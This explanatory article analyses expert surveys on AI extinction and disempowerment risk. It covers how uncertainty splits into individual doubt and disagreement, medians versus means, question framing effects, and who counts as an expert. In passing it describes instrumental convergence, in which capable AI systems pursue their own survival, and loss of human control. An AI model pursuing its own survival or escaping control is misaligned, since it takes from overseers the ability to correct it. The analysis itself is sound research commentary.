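# Measuring AI researchers' uncertainty about the risks of AI, and what it means for policy

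## What would it mean to measure uncertainty about the risks of AI?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities or estimates, using a set procedure, when direct data are lacking. Volcanologists use it to judge the chance of an eruption. For more than a decade, researchers have also used it for artificial intelligence, asking the people who build and study AI systems how fast the technology will advance and how badly it could go. The worst outcome they usually ask about is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, called disempowerment.

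One of the largest of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 authors took part in October 2023 and that the median answer for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. Prominent researchers disagree widely about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

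The 5% could mean that the field is fairly sure things will go well, that it is split, or that nobody knows.

### Unsure, divided, or unable to know

Individual uncertainty is how unsure one person is. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because, as he writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it."

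Disagreement is how far apart people's answers are. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about as much as two people can, but both are sure of their answers.

A question can also be open, meaning that nobody has the evidence or method to settle it, however confident the people working on it feel. Ten experts might all confidently answer 1% because they rely on the same untested assumption, and the question would still be open. The risk of AI is open in this sense. Grace and colleagues write that there are no established ways of making such judgments well. They also list formal models of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, with median dates ranging from 2052 to after 3000.

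An average can easily hide the difference between doubt and disagreement. If all ten experts on panel A say 50%, while five on panel B say 0% and five say 100%, both panels average 50%. But everyone on panel A is as unsure as possible, while nobody on panel B has any doubt. Unlike panel A's answers, panel B's also show that five of the ten experts are completely wrong.

The difference has an exact form. For a yes-or-no event, the variance *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unsettled a probability *p* leaves the matter. It is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. If expert *i* gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the average over *n* experts is *p̄*, then

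$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total variance of the pooled answer. On the right, the first term is average individual uncertainty and the last is disagreement. The total is 0.25 in both panels, but it consists entirely of individual uncertainty in panel A and entirely of disagreement in panel B.

Real answers fall in between. The preprint of the ESPAI paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the basic extinction question. With those figures, the equation gives a total of about 0.136, of which roughly 61% is individual uncertainty and 39% is disagreement. The equation does not measure how open the question is.

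When forecasters predict a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, they can give a range, and the variation in their forecasts can again be split into individual uncertainty and disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts who answer new questions each month for the Forecasting Research Institute. Across the questions that allowed a range, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement 51%. For one question, the experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them gave a best estimate of 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was nearly as wide, running from 10% to 43%.

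But disagreement can also grow without individual forecasters becoming less certain. According to *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), when inflation is below its target, forecasters disagree more about where it is heading, while each stays as confident as before. In that case, the spread of forecasts would be a misleading measure of how unsure the forecasters felt.

### What a single percentage means

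The answers to the extinction question are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Someone with a 5% credence in a catastrophe thinks it is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty.

We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against what happens. If she says "30%" on hundreds of days, we can count whether it rained on about 30% of them. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. We can't measure it this way for human extinction caused by AI, which can happen at most once. Survival would be compatible with both a 5% and a 40% estimate of the risk, and after extinction nobody would be left to compare them. An outsider can still check whether a person's credences are consistent (extinction within 100 years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time), but consistent credences may all be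 far from the truth.

A single percentage also doesn't show how firmly a researcher holds that estimate. One researcher may say 5% after years of studying the arguments, while another may say 5% only because the survey asked for a number, and would say 20% after a conversation with a colleague.

Surveys then reduce many credences to one figure, usually a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%, close to the real figures of 5% and 16.2%. If the most worried researcher moves from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.6% and the median stays at 5%. A worried minority can therefore grow far more worried without changing the median. The mean reflects that minority's worry, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot.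 Neither figure is the "true" view of the field. Deciding which to use, or whether another formula would be better, is a separate problem.

### The parts of a well-posed question

An answer of 5% means very little unless the question specifies the outcome, the period and any condition that the respondent has to assume. For example, "P(doom)" is slang for a person's credence that AI will end in disaster, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for existential catastrophe, for human extinction and for permanent disempowerment. The main survey questions differ in the outcome, the period and the conditions they specify.

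| Question | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, overall impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | The long run | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point |
| ESPAI, extinction, basic version | Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | None stated | None |
| ESPAI, extinction, control version | Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control advanced AI | None stated | None |
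| ESPAI, extinction, dated version | Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | Next 100 years | None |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | AI progress by 2030 is slow, or rapid |

The ESPAI outcome is ambiguous. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, its lead researcher says that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between literal extinction and disempowerment or other very bad outcomes, though there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. A headline such as "researchers see a 5% risk of extinction" may therefore overstate what many of them had in mind. The LEAP outcome is clearer because one can in principle count deaths, but it covers a different set of events. It would include a disaster that killed a billion people even if everyone else recovered, which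 the ESPAI outcome would not. Only the ESPAI outcome would include a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died.

The conditions in a survey question matter because a respondent may doubt they will be met. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent might think there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 20% chance that it will end extremely badly if it does. They would answer 20% to a question that assumes HLMI, but put the overall risk from HLMI at 10%.

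Estimates of AI risk can vary widely with the period they cover and the conditions they assume. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave the catastrophe defined in the report a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, assuming slow AI progress. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest, even though the experts and the outcome were the same throughout. Quoting any one of these as "the experts' estimate" without the date and scenario would be close to meaningless.

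The results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll in which the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered a question adapted from ESPAI. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI authors surveyed in ESPAI. Small changes in wording and format may explain part of the gap, as may the more than two years of AI progress between the polls. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, which probably contributed to the gap too.

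### Who counts as an expert

It is hard to decide whom to poll for expert opinion on the risks of AI, because no profession is trained in everything the question covers. A judgment about catastrophe from AI draws on knowledge of how the systems work, what companies will build next, how a system might escape control, how governments and markets would react, and how to turn all of that into a probability.

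ESPAI surveys people who have published machine-learning papers. They know how the systems work and have seen the pace of progress firsthand. Grace and colleagues caution that these people are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape the technology. Only about a tenth of them reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many researchers are also unfamiliar with specialist arguments about AI risk. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems with very different final aims would still pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. About 63% had either never heard of the idea or had only heard of it.

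Safety specialists know those arguments well. In Field's sample they knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning, though there were only about ten of them and most came through a single fellowship. The bigger difficulty is how people enter the specialty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's answers in between. Each of its 272 experts had at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantive publications. That is a sensible test of knowledge, but it excludes some people ESPAI could include, such as a researcher who looked into AI risk for a month, found it unconvincing and went back to computer vision.

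Staff at the leading AI companies see new systems before anyone else and know what their employers plan. They also have a personal stake in the answer, through their careers and often through shares. Few of them appear in surveys. In the Delphi study, for example, only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, usually on geopolitics. They are good at turning mixed evidence into numerical estimates. Their record comes from questions that have since resolved, and nobody yet knows how accurate they are on questions about 2100. Economists and other social scientists should know how slowly firms adopt new tools and where bottlenecks form, but there is no reason to expect them to know whether a training method will give a machine goals its makers did not intend.

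The choice of whom to ask seems to matter less for questions about AI's progress and adoption than for questions about extinction. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its first three rounds, compares computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on questions about topics such as driverless taxis, drug sales and electricity. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The gap was wider in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, cited by Grace and colleagues, where the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%. An official who asked only the experts would get a figure about eight times higher than one who asked only the superforecasters.

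### Opinion and risk

Even with a well-posed question and a well-chosen group, a survey measures only opinion, though it can do so very precisely. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the mean of 16.2% has a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way, provided the respondents resemble the people who did not reply. Another ten thousand answers would shrink that error but would not add evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where the confidence band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample had grown, not because the respondents' predictions had converged.

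Even professionals can confuse the share of people who hold a view with the probability that the view is right. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best description of the world at that time. The average forecast was that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this forecast of future opinions as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote is not the probability that the candidate wins, and the institute corrected the wording.

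Credences are evidence about the risk itself only to the extent that the people who hold them know something relevant, and a survey cannot establish that by counting how many people hold each view. AI Impacts advises readers to treat its respondents' figures as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Its narrower defense of collecting them is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which could reasonably have reassured the public. Because that was a claim about opinion, a survey of opinion was enough to refute it.

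## What do AI researchers say when asked for a probability?

The first polls were small and mostly about timing. In 2009, Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field that tries to build machines with the full range of human mental abilities. Most expected human-level AI within decades, which is unsurprising for people who had chosen to work on it, but they disagreed sharply about which milestones would come first.

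The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked about risk, in a questionnaire they sent in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They received 170 replies. Respondents had to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would one day exist, and then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (an existential catastrophe). On average they gave 18% to "extremely bad" and 13% to "on balance bad", for a total of 31% on a bad result.

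The groups differed a lot. The AGI conference-goers gave "extremely bad" an average probability of 24%, and the most-cited authors gave it 8%, although the 8% is a rough figure because only 29 of the 100 replied. The combined 18% therefore depended on how many people from each group answered. If the other 71 most-cited authors had replied and also given 8%, the combined figure would have dropped to about 15%.

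### Asking published authors, 2016 to 2022

Katja Grace and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in the first ESPAI, in 2016. They invited everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 people answered. Having a paper accepted has little to do with one's opinion of AGI, so they at least did not favor people already interested in the subject when choosing whom to invite. According to AI Impacts, the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

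The team kept the five-way question about long-run effects but asked it about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which must be able to do every task, not just most jobs. The median respondent gave a 20% probability to an "extremely good" outcome and 5% to an "extremely bad" one, with human extinction now given as the example.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to authors from the same two conferences in late 2019. More than 500 people took part in their survey, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Their definition of human-level machine intelligence only required machines to do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person paid to do it. Respondents may have thought such machines would be less dangerous than ones that could do everything, which would explain a lower answer, but nobody tested this.

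When AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. Of about 4,270 people invited, 738 responded. A quarter of those who answered the question said 0%, and 48% said 10% or more. Only about 27% gave an answer between those two, so the median of 5% was not a typical view.

In 2022, the median answer was 5%, but 48% of respondents said 10% or more. If another two or three in every hundred had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. Because people tend to answer questions like this with round numbers, the median can stay the same while opinion shifts a good deal, and then change suddenly.

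The 2022 survey also added direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI advances in general would cause one of these outcomes, and a 10% chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would.

In the same summer, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They asked the researchers to agree or disagree with a statement rather than give a probability, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

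Researchers could agree with this statement without fearing a catastrophe, although Improve the News' *Survey* ran the result under a headline saying that 36% of them "fear" a nuclear-level one. Two researchers could both put the chance at 1%, and one might agree because they consider that plausible while the other disagrees because they consider it too low. The outcome also differs from the one in ESPAI, because humanity could recover from a nuclear war. The result does show that, before the release of ChatGPT, worry about very large disasters was not confined to people who study AI safety.

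### The 2023 survey

The largest ESPAI round with published results ran from October 5 to 24, 2023. The team added four publication venues to the original two, looked up authors' email addresses, and offered participants $50. They invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article critical of the survey, and 2,778 answered. Those who answered may not be representative of everyone invited. The questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the two rounds are unusually easy to compare.

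On the five-way question about HLMI, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% for the third time. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

Many of these people were optimists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines a "net optimist" as someone who thinks good outcomes from HLMI are more likely than bad ones. For example, a researcher might give 25% to "extremely good", 40% to "on balance good", 20% to "more or less neutral", 10% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad". This researcher thinks good outcomes are more than four times as likely as bad ones, but still sees a 5% chance of something like human extinction.

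About 68% of respondents were net optimists, and 48% of those optimists, or about a third of everyone surveyed, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Sorting researchers into "doomers" and "optimists" therefore hides that a large part of the field thinks AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly.

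The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment came in three versions. About half of the participants got the basic version, and about a quarter got each of the other two.

| Version of the question, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

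Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The 51% must be for the version about loss of control, since only that version had a median of 10%. Its median was twice that of the others, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was at most about ten percentage points larger. It is odd that the share was larger at all, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers.

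News reports have confused the medians with the much higher means. IFLScience called the 5% figure for extinction the "mean prediction", but 5% was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high.

Respondents also answered questions about how a disaster might come about. One was about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over nearly all research and development, including AI research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for such an explosion is broadly correct. But they gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that this would happen within thirty years. The typical respondent therefore took a very fast takeoff seriously but did not expect one. This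 matters for the extinction figures because a slower transition would leave more time to notice problems.

The researchers were also concerned about risks other than extinction. More than half said that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about each of three risks, which were AI increasing misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and worsening inequality. All three could happen without HLMI or a machine with goals of its own.

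### What researchers bring up unprompted

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran a survey with more than 4,000 respondents, more than any round of ESPAI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team criticizes the practice of asking researchers for probabilities, and instead asked an open question: "What worries you most about AI?"

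They then experimented with automated methods before reading and sorting thousands of answers by hand. In their summary for the research program Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they say the survey suggests the answer is no. They also say the answers are valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not for predicting anything.

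Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought it had more risks than benefits.

This is mostly compatible with ESPAI. Many drivers, asked what worries them most about driving, will say traffic or the price of fuel, though hardly any would deny that they could die in a crash. Similarly, a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening and extinction seems remote. The open question records what is already on people's minds, so it can miss risks they would acknowledge if asked for a probability.

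There is disagreement about whether an open question or a request for a probability gives better evidence. The argument for the open question is that it doesn't suggest answers or push people to make up a number. But it will usually miss a small probability of an enormous loss, because people rarely worry most about small probabilities. An engineer who thinks a dam has a 2% chance of bursting may complain first about the budget, but anyone deciding whether to reinforce the dam would still want to know about the 2% chance.

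Together, the two surveys suggest that most AI researchers will accept a small but serious chance of catastrophe when asked, but that few spend much time thinking about it. Neither survey supports the claim that AI researchers as a group are alarmed.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of ESPAI in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". They should be interesting because ChatGPT had been out for less than a year when researchers answered the 2023 round, and both that round and the London survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

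### Safety leaders in 2026

The highest estimates come from people who work on the risk full time. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, polled the expected attendees. Fifty-nine let the organizers publish their answers. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

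The question did not mention AI, so respondents who feared an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war should have counted those risks too. At least one said that most of their probability of full extinction came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. AI was surely the main concern for most of this group, but the 25% includes other risks, and we can't tell how much of it comes from AI.

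Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different answers.

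The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. It would be natural to conclude that safety leaders are convinced of disaster and merely differ about how convinced, but that isn't what the numbers show. With a mean of 34.1% and a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, the equation for splitting variance gives

$$0.341\times 0.659\approx 0.225,\qquad 0.242^2\approx 0.059$$

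The first number is the total variance and the second is the part due to disagreement, about 26%. The remaining 74% is individual uncertainty, compared with about 61% for the basic extinction question in ESPAI. The safety leaders were much more worried than the average AI author, but individual uncertainty made up a larger share of the variance in their answers.

The safety leaders also expected powerful AI sooner. Their median date for an even chance of AGI, defined as systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Those who gave earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timing therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the correlation squared), so leaders who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether humanity will survive it.

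None of this shows whether the wider field or the safety leaders are right. Because of how people enter the specialty, a poll of its leaders was always going to produce high numbers. Some critics thought the group was narrower still, and one estimated that the kind of people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organizer agreed that an event on existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the critics exaggerated the influence of the meeting's reading list on the answers. On the other hand, the safety leaders have examined the question for longer than almost anyone else, and if the arguments for high risk are good, studying them should make people more worried. A poll can't show whether they became worried by studying the risk or studied it because they were already worried.

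Estimates in this range reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes readers' shock at learning that AI researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far more. An estimate of 10% was not new, since more than a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had given at least that. But the estimates that individual researchers choose to publish are a poor guide to what researchers in general think, because someone who puts the risk at 0.5% has much less reason to announce it.

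### Wanting to slow down

Some surveys ask researchers what they want to happen rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. The 2023 ESPAI asked participants what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The Decoder reports that about 35% preferred slower progress, a similar share preferred faster progress, and 27% were happy with the current pace. The 15.6% who wanted *much* faster progress outnumbered those who wanted much slower progress by three to one.

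Three years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The difference of 15 or 20 points from the 2023 figure does not show that opinion in the field shifted by that much, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general. A researcher can want better medical imaging as soon as possible and also want the largest companies to stop building ever more capable general systems. The two groups of respondents may also differ.

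Support for slowing down doesn't reveal a researcher's probability estimate either. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% may favor slowing down because they find even that risk to everyone's lives appalling, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose slowing down because they expect less careful developers to take the lead. The November result is about what researchers want, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that their estimates of the risk have gone up.

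### What stays the same and what changes

The surveys that asked about an extremely bad outcome, or about extinction or disempowerment, give the following results.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | "Extremely bad" effect of machines that can do most jobs | Mean 18% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 AI authors | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Median 5% |
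| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 500 AI authors in the whole survey | Same, for machines that can do almost every task | Median 2% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 AI authors | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Median 5%; 48% gave at least 10% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | Median 5%, mean 9%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Same | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, three versions | Medians 5%, 10% and 5% |
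| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The most stable result is that the typical researcher surveyed gives a low but far from negligible probability of an extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% in all three rounds of ESPAI, which spanned seven years and had samples of very different sizes. The median for the question about control was higher, at 10% in both 2022 and 2023. A chance result in one sample would be unlikely to recur so consistently.

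The median held steady, but the share of authors giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Sampling error is only about two percentage points for the smaller survey, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The added venues probably don't explain it either, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that authors from the four new venues and the two original ones had similar opinions. Different kinds of people may have replied, or some researchers may have become less worried. The answers to this question don't support the common story that ChatGPT frightened AI researchers.

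Forecasts of timing moved much more. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060, and by October 2023 that date had come forward to 2047. In the six years before 2022, it had moved by only one year. The five-way question assumes HLMI, so becoming surer that it will arrive is no reason to change the answer. Respondents would raise their estimates only if they thought an earlier arrival was more dangerous, for instance because it left less time to prepare, and on this evidence most of them did not.

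The largest differences are between groups of people, and they predate ChatGPT. In 2012–13, the most-cited authors gave an average of 8% to an extremely bad outcome, while AGI conference-goers gave 24% on the same questionnaire. A much larger group of AI authors gave 9% in 2023, and safety leaders gave 34% to a somewhat different outcome in 2026. The definitions vary and some of the samples are tiny, so the exact figures don't deserve much trust. But the gap between the two groups in 2012–13 is much larger than the gap between the two groups of authors, even though AI made extraordinary progress in the ten years between their surveys.

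## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Comparing the answers of different groups makes sense only if the answers reflect what people believe rather than how the question was phrased. A framing effect occurs when the wording or format of a question changes the answers even though its content stays the same. The ESPAI team looked for such effects by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. Because the assignment was random, the groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the question.

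### Years or probabilities

The team asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view would express the same view either way. If she thinks there is an even chance within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" for 50% in the first format and "50%" for 20 years in the second.

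In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines both formats, because the team fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves from both groups.

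Nobody has established why this happens. One possibility is that asking for the year in which the probability reaches 50% suggests that it will get there fairly soon, while asking for the probability within ten years lets a cautious person write a small number. A researcher with only a vague sense that HLMI is some way off might say 20 years when asked for the 50% year, but 5%, 20% and 45% when asked about 10, 20 and 40 years. The second set of answers puts an even chance more than 40 years away.

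The effect distorts comparisons over time less, because the team used the same two formats in every round. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, although it is unclear what date they expected. Ezra Karger, who led the research on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), makes a related case for repeated surveys in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Economists have regularly asked professional forecasters about inflation and unemployment since the 1960s, and Karger wants forecasts of existential risk that can likewise show how beliefs change.

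### Every task or every job

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date 69 years later. The ESPAI team asked some respondents about HLMI, whose definition covers every *task*, and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and an even chance of full automation by 2116.

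This is very odd, because jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job would still need a person. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because respondents were asked under both definitions to consider only whether automation was feasible. Yet in all three published rounds, the forecasts for jobs have been more than sixty years later than those for tasks.

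The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all jobs, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking first about a job that seems hard to automate, such as midwife or judge, may well lead people to give a later date, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not establish the cause of the gap. The gap is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

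The trend in expert opinion also depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for tasks hardly moved, but the date for jobs went from 2136 to 2164. Over the next year, the date for tasks became 13 years earlier and the date for jobs 48 years earlier. Anyone following only the question about jobs would have concluded that researchers lost a lot of confidence in AI and then suddenly regained it.

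The team also tried an indirect approach, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all jobs. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date as a summary of what researchers believed, though the projection assumes a constant pace and covers single areas of AI rather than everything people can do.

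### One in how many?

Those two effects concern dates, but the XPT team found a far larger effect on estimates of the risk itself. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the team showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the answers to the follow-up were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of that size turns 2% into something like one in tens of millions.

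If AI researchers respond the same way, a median of 5% is not very informative. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives several reasons to doubt that they do in AI Impacts' answers to critics. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many people also answered 10% or more, and if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 50% means. Grace adds that if the effect were real, people who think about the subject for longer should come across other examples of rare events and lower their estimates. But respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

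These are good arguments against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote down a larger one, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no number in mind at all. A researcher may believe only that extinction is "possible but unlikely" and pick a figure that seems suitable given how the question is asked. 5% seems low on a scale from 0 to 100, while one in a million might seem low after reading about lightning. Both answers would be sincere, but neither would tell us much about the size of the risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) made roughly this point, suggesting that some people express the same opinion with very different numbers depending on the format.

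An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but as the reader pointed out, the original effect was a factor of almost a million, so a smaller one could still be very large. If the change of format cut experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, a 5% risk would become 1 in 20,000.

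The team also changed two things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. The low numbers may have come from the examples of rare events or from the "1 in X" format, which people mostly see used for lotteries and freak accidents. A commenter proposed separating the two by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group fairly common events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. That experiment would be most useful with AI researchers instead of college graduates.

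Even a successful replication would not show which format gives better answers. Examples of rare events may help people who have never had to distinguish 0.1% from 0.0001%. But they may also lower estimates by prompting people to compare AI with lightning, which they have no particular reason to do.

### Five outcomes or one

Within ESPAI, changing the wording of the extinction question had much smaller effects, and the median was 5% or 10% in every version. The mean varied more. In 2023 it was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome on the question about five possible outcomes of HLMI, and 16.2% on the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was also higher on the direct question (47%, compared with 38%).

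The direct question nearly doubles the mean, although one would expect the five-way question to produce higher estimates, since it assumes that HLMI will exist and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. This is probably because people have to divide 100% among all five outcomes in the five-way question, while someone who is asked only about extinction can write 30% without considering what else might happen. For anyone who wants a single number, the choice of question therefore matters more than the stable median suggests.

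Some changes to a question make no difference. In 2023 the team asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and giving half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about biases in AI, did not change the answers.

### A blank box or a list

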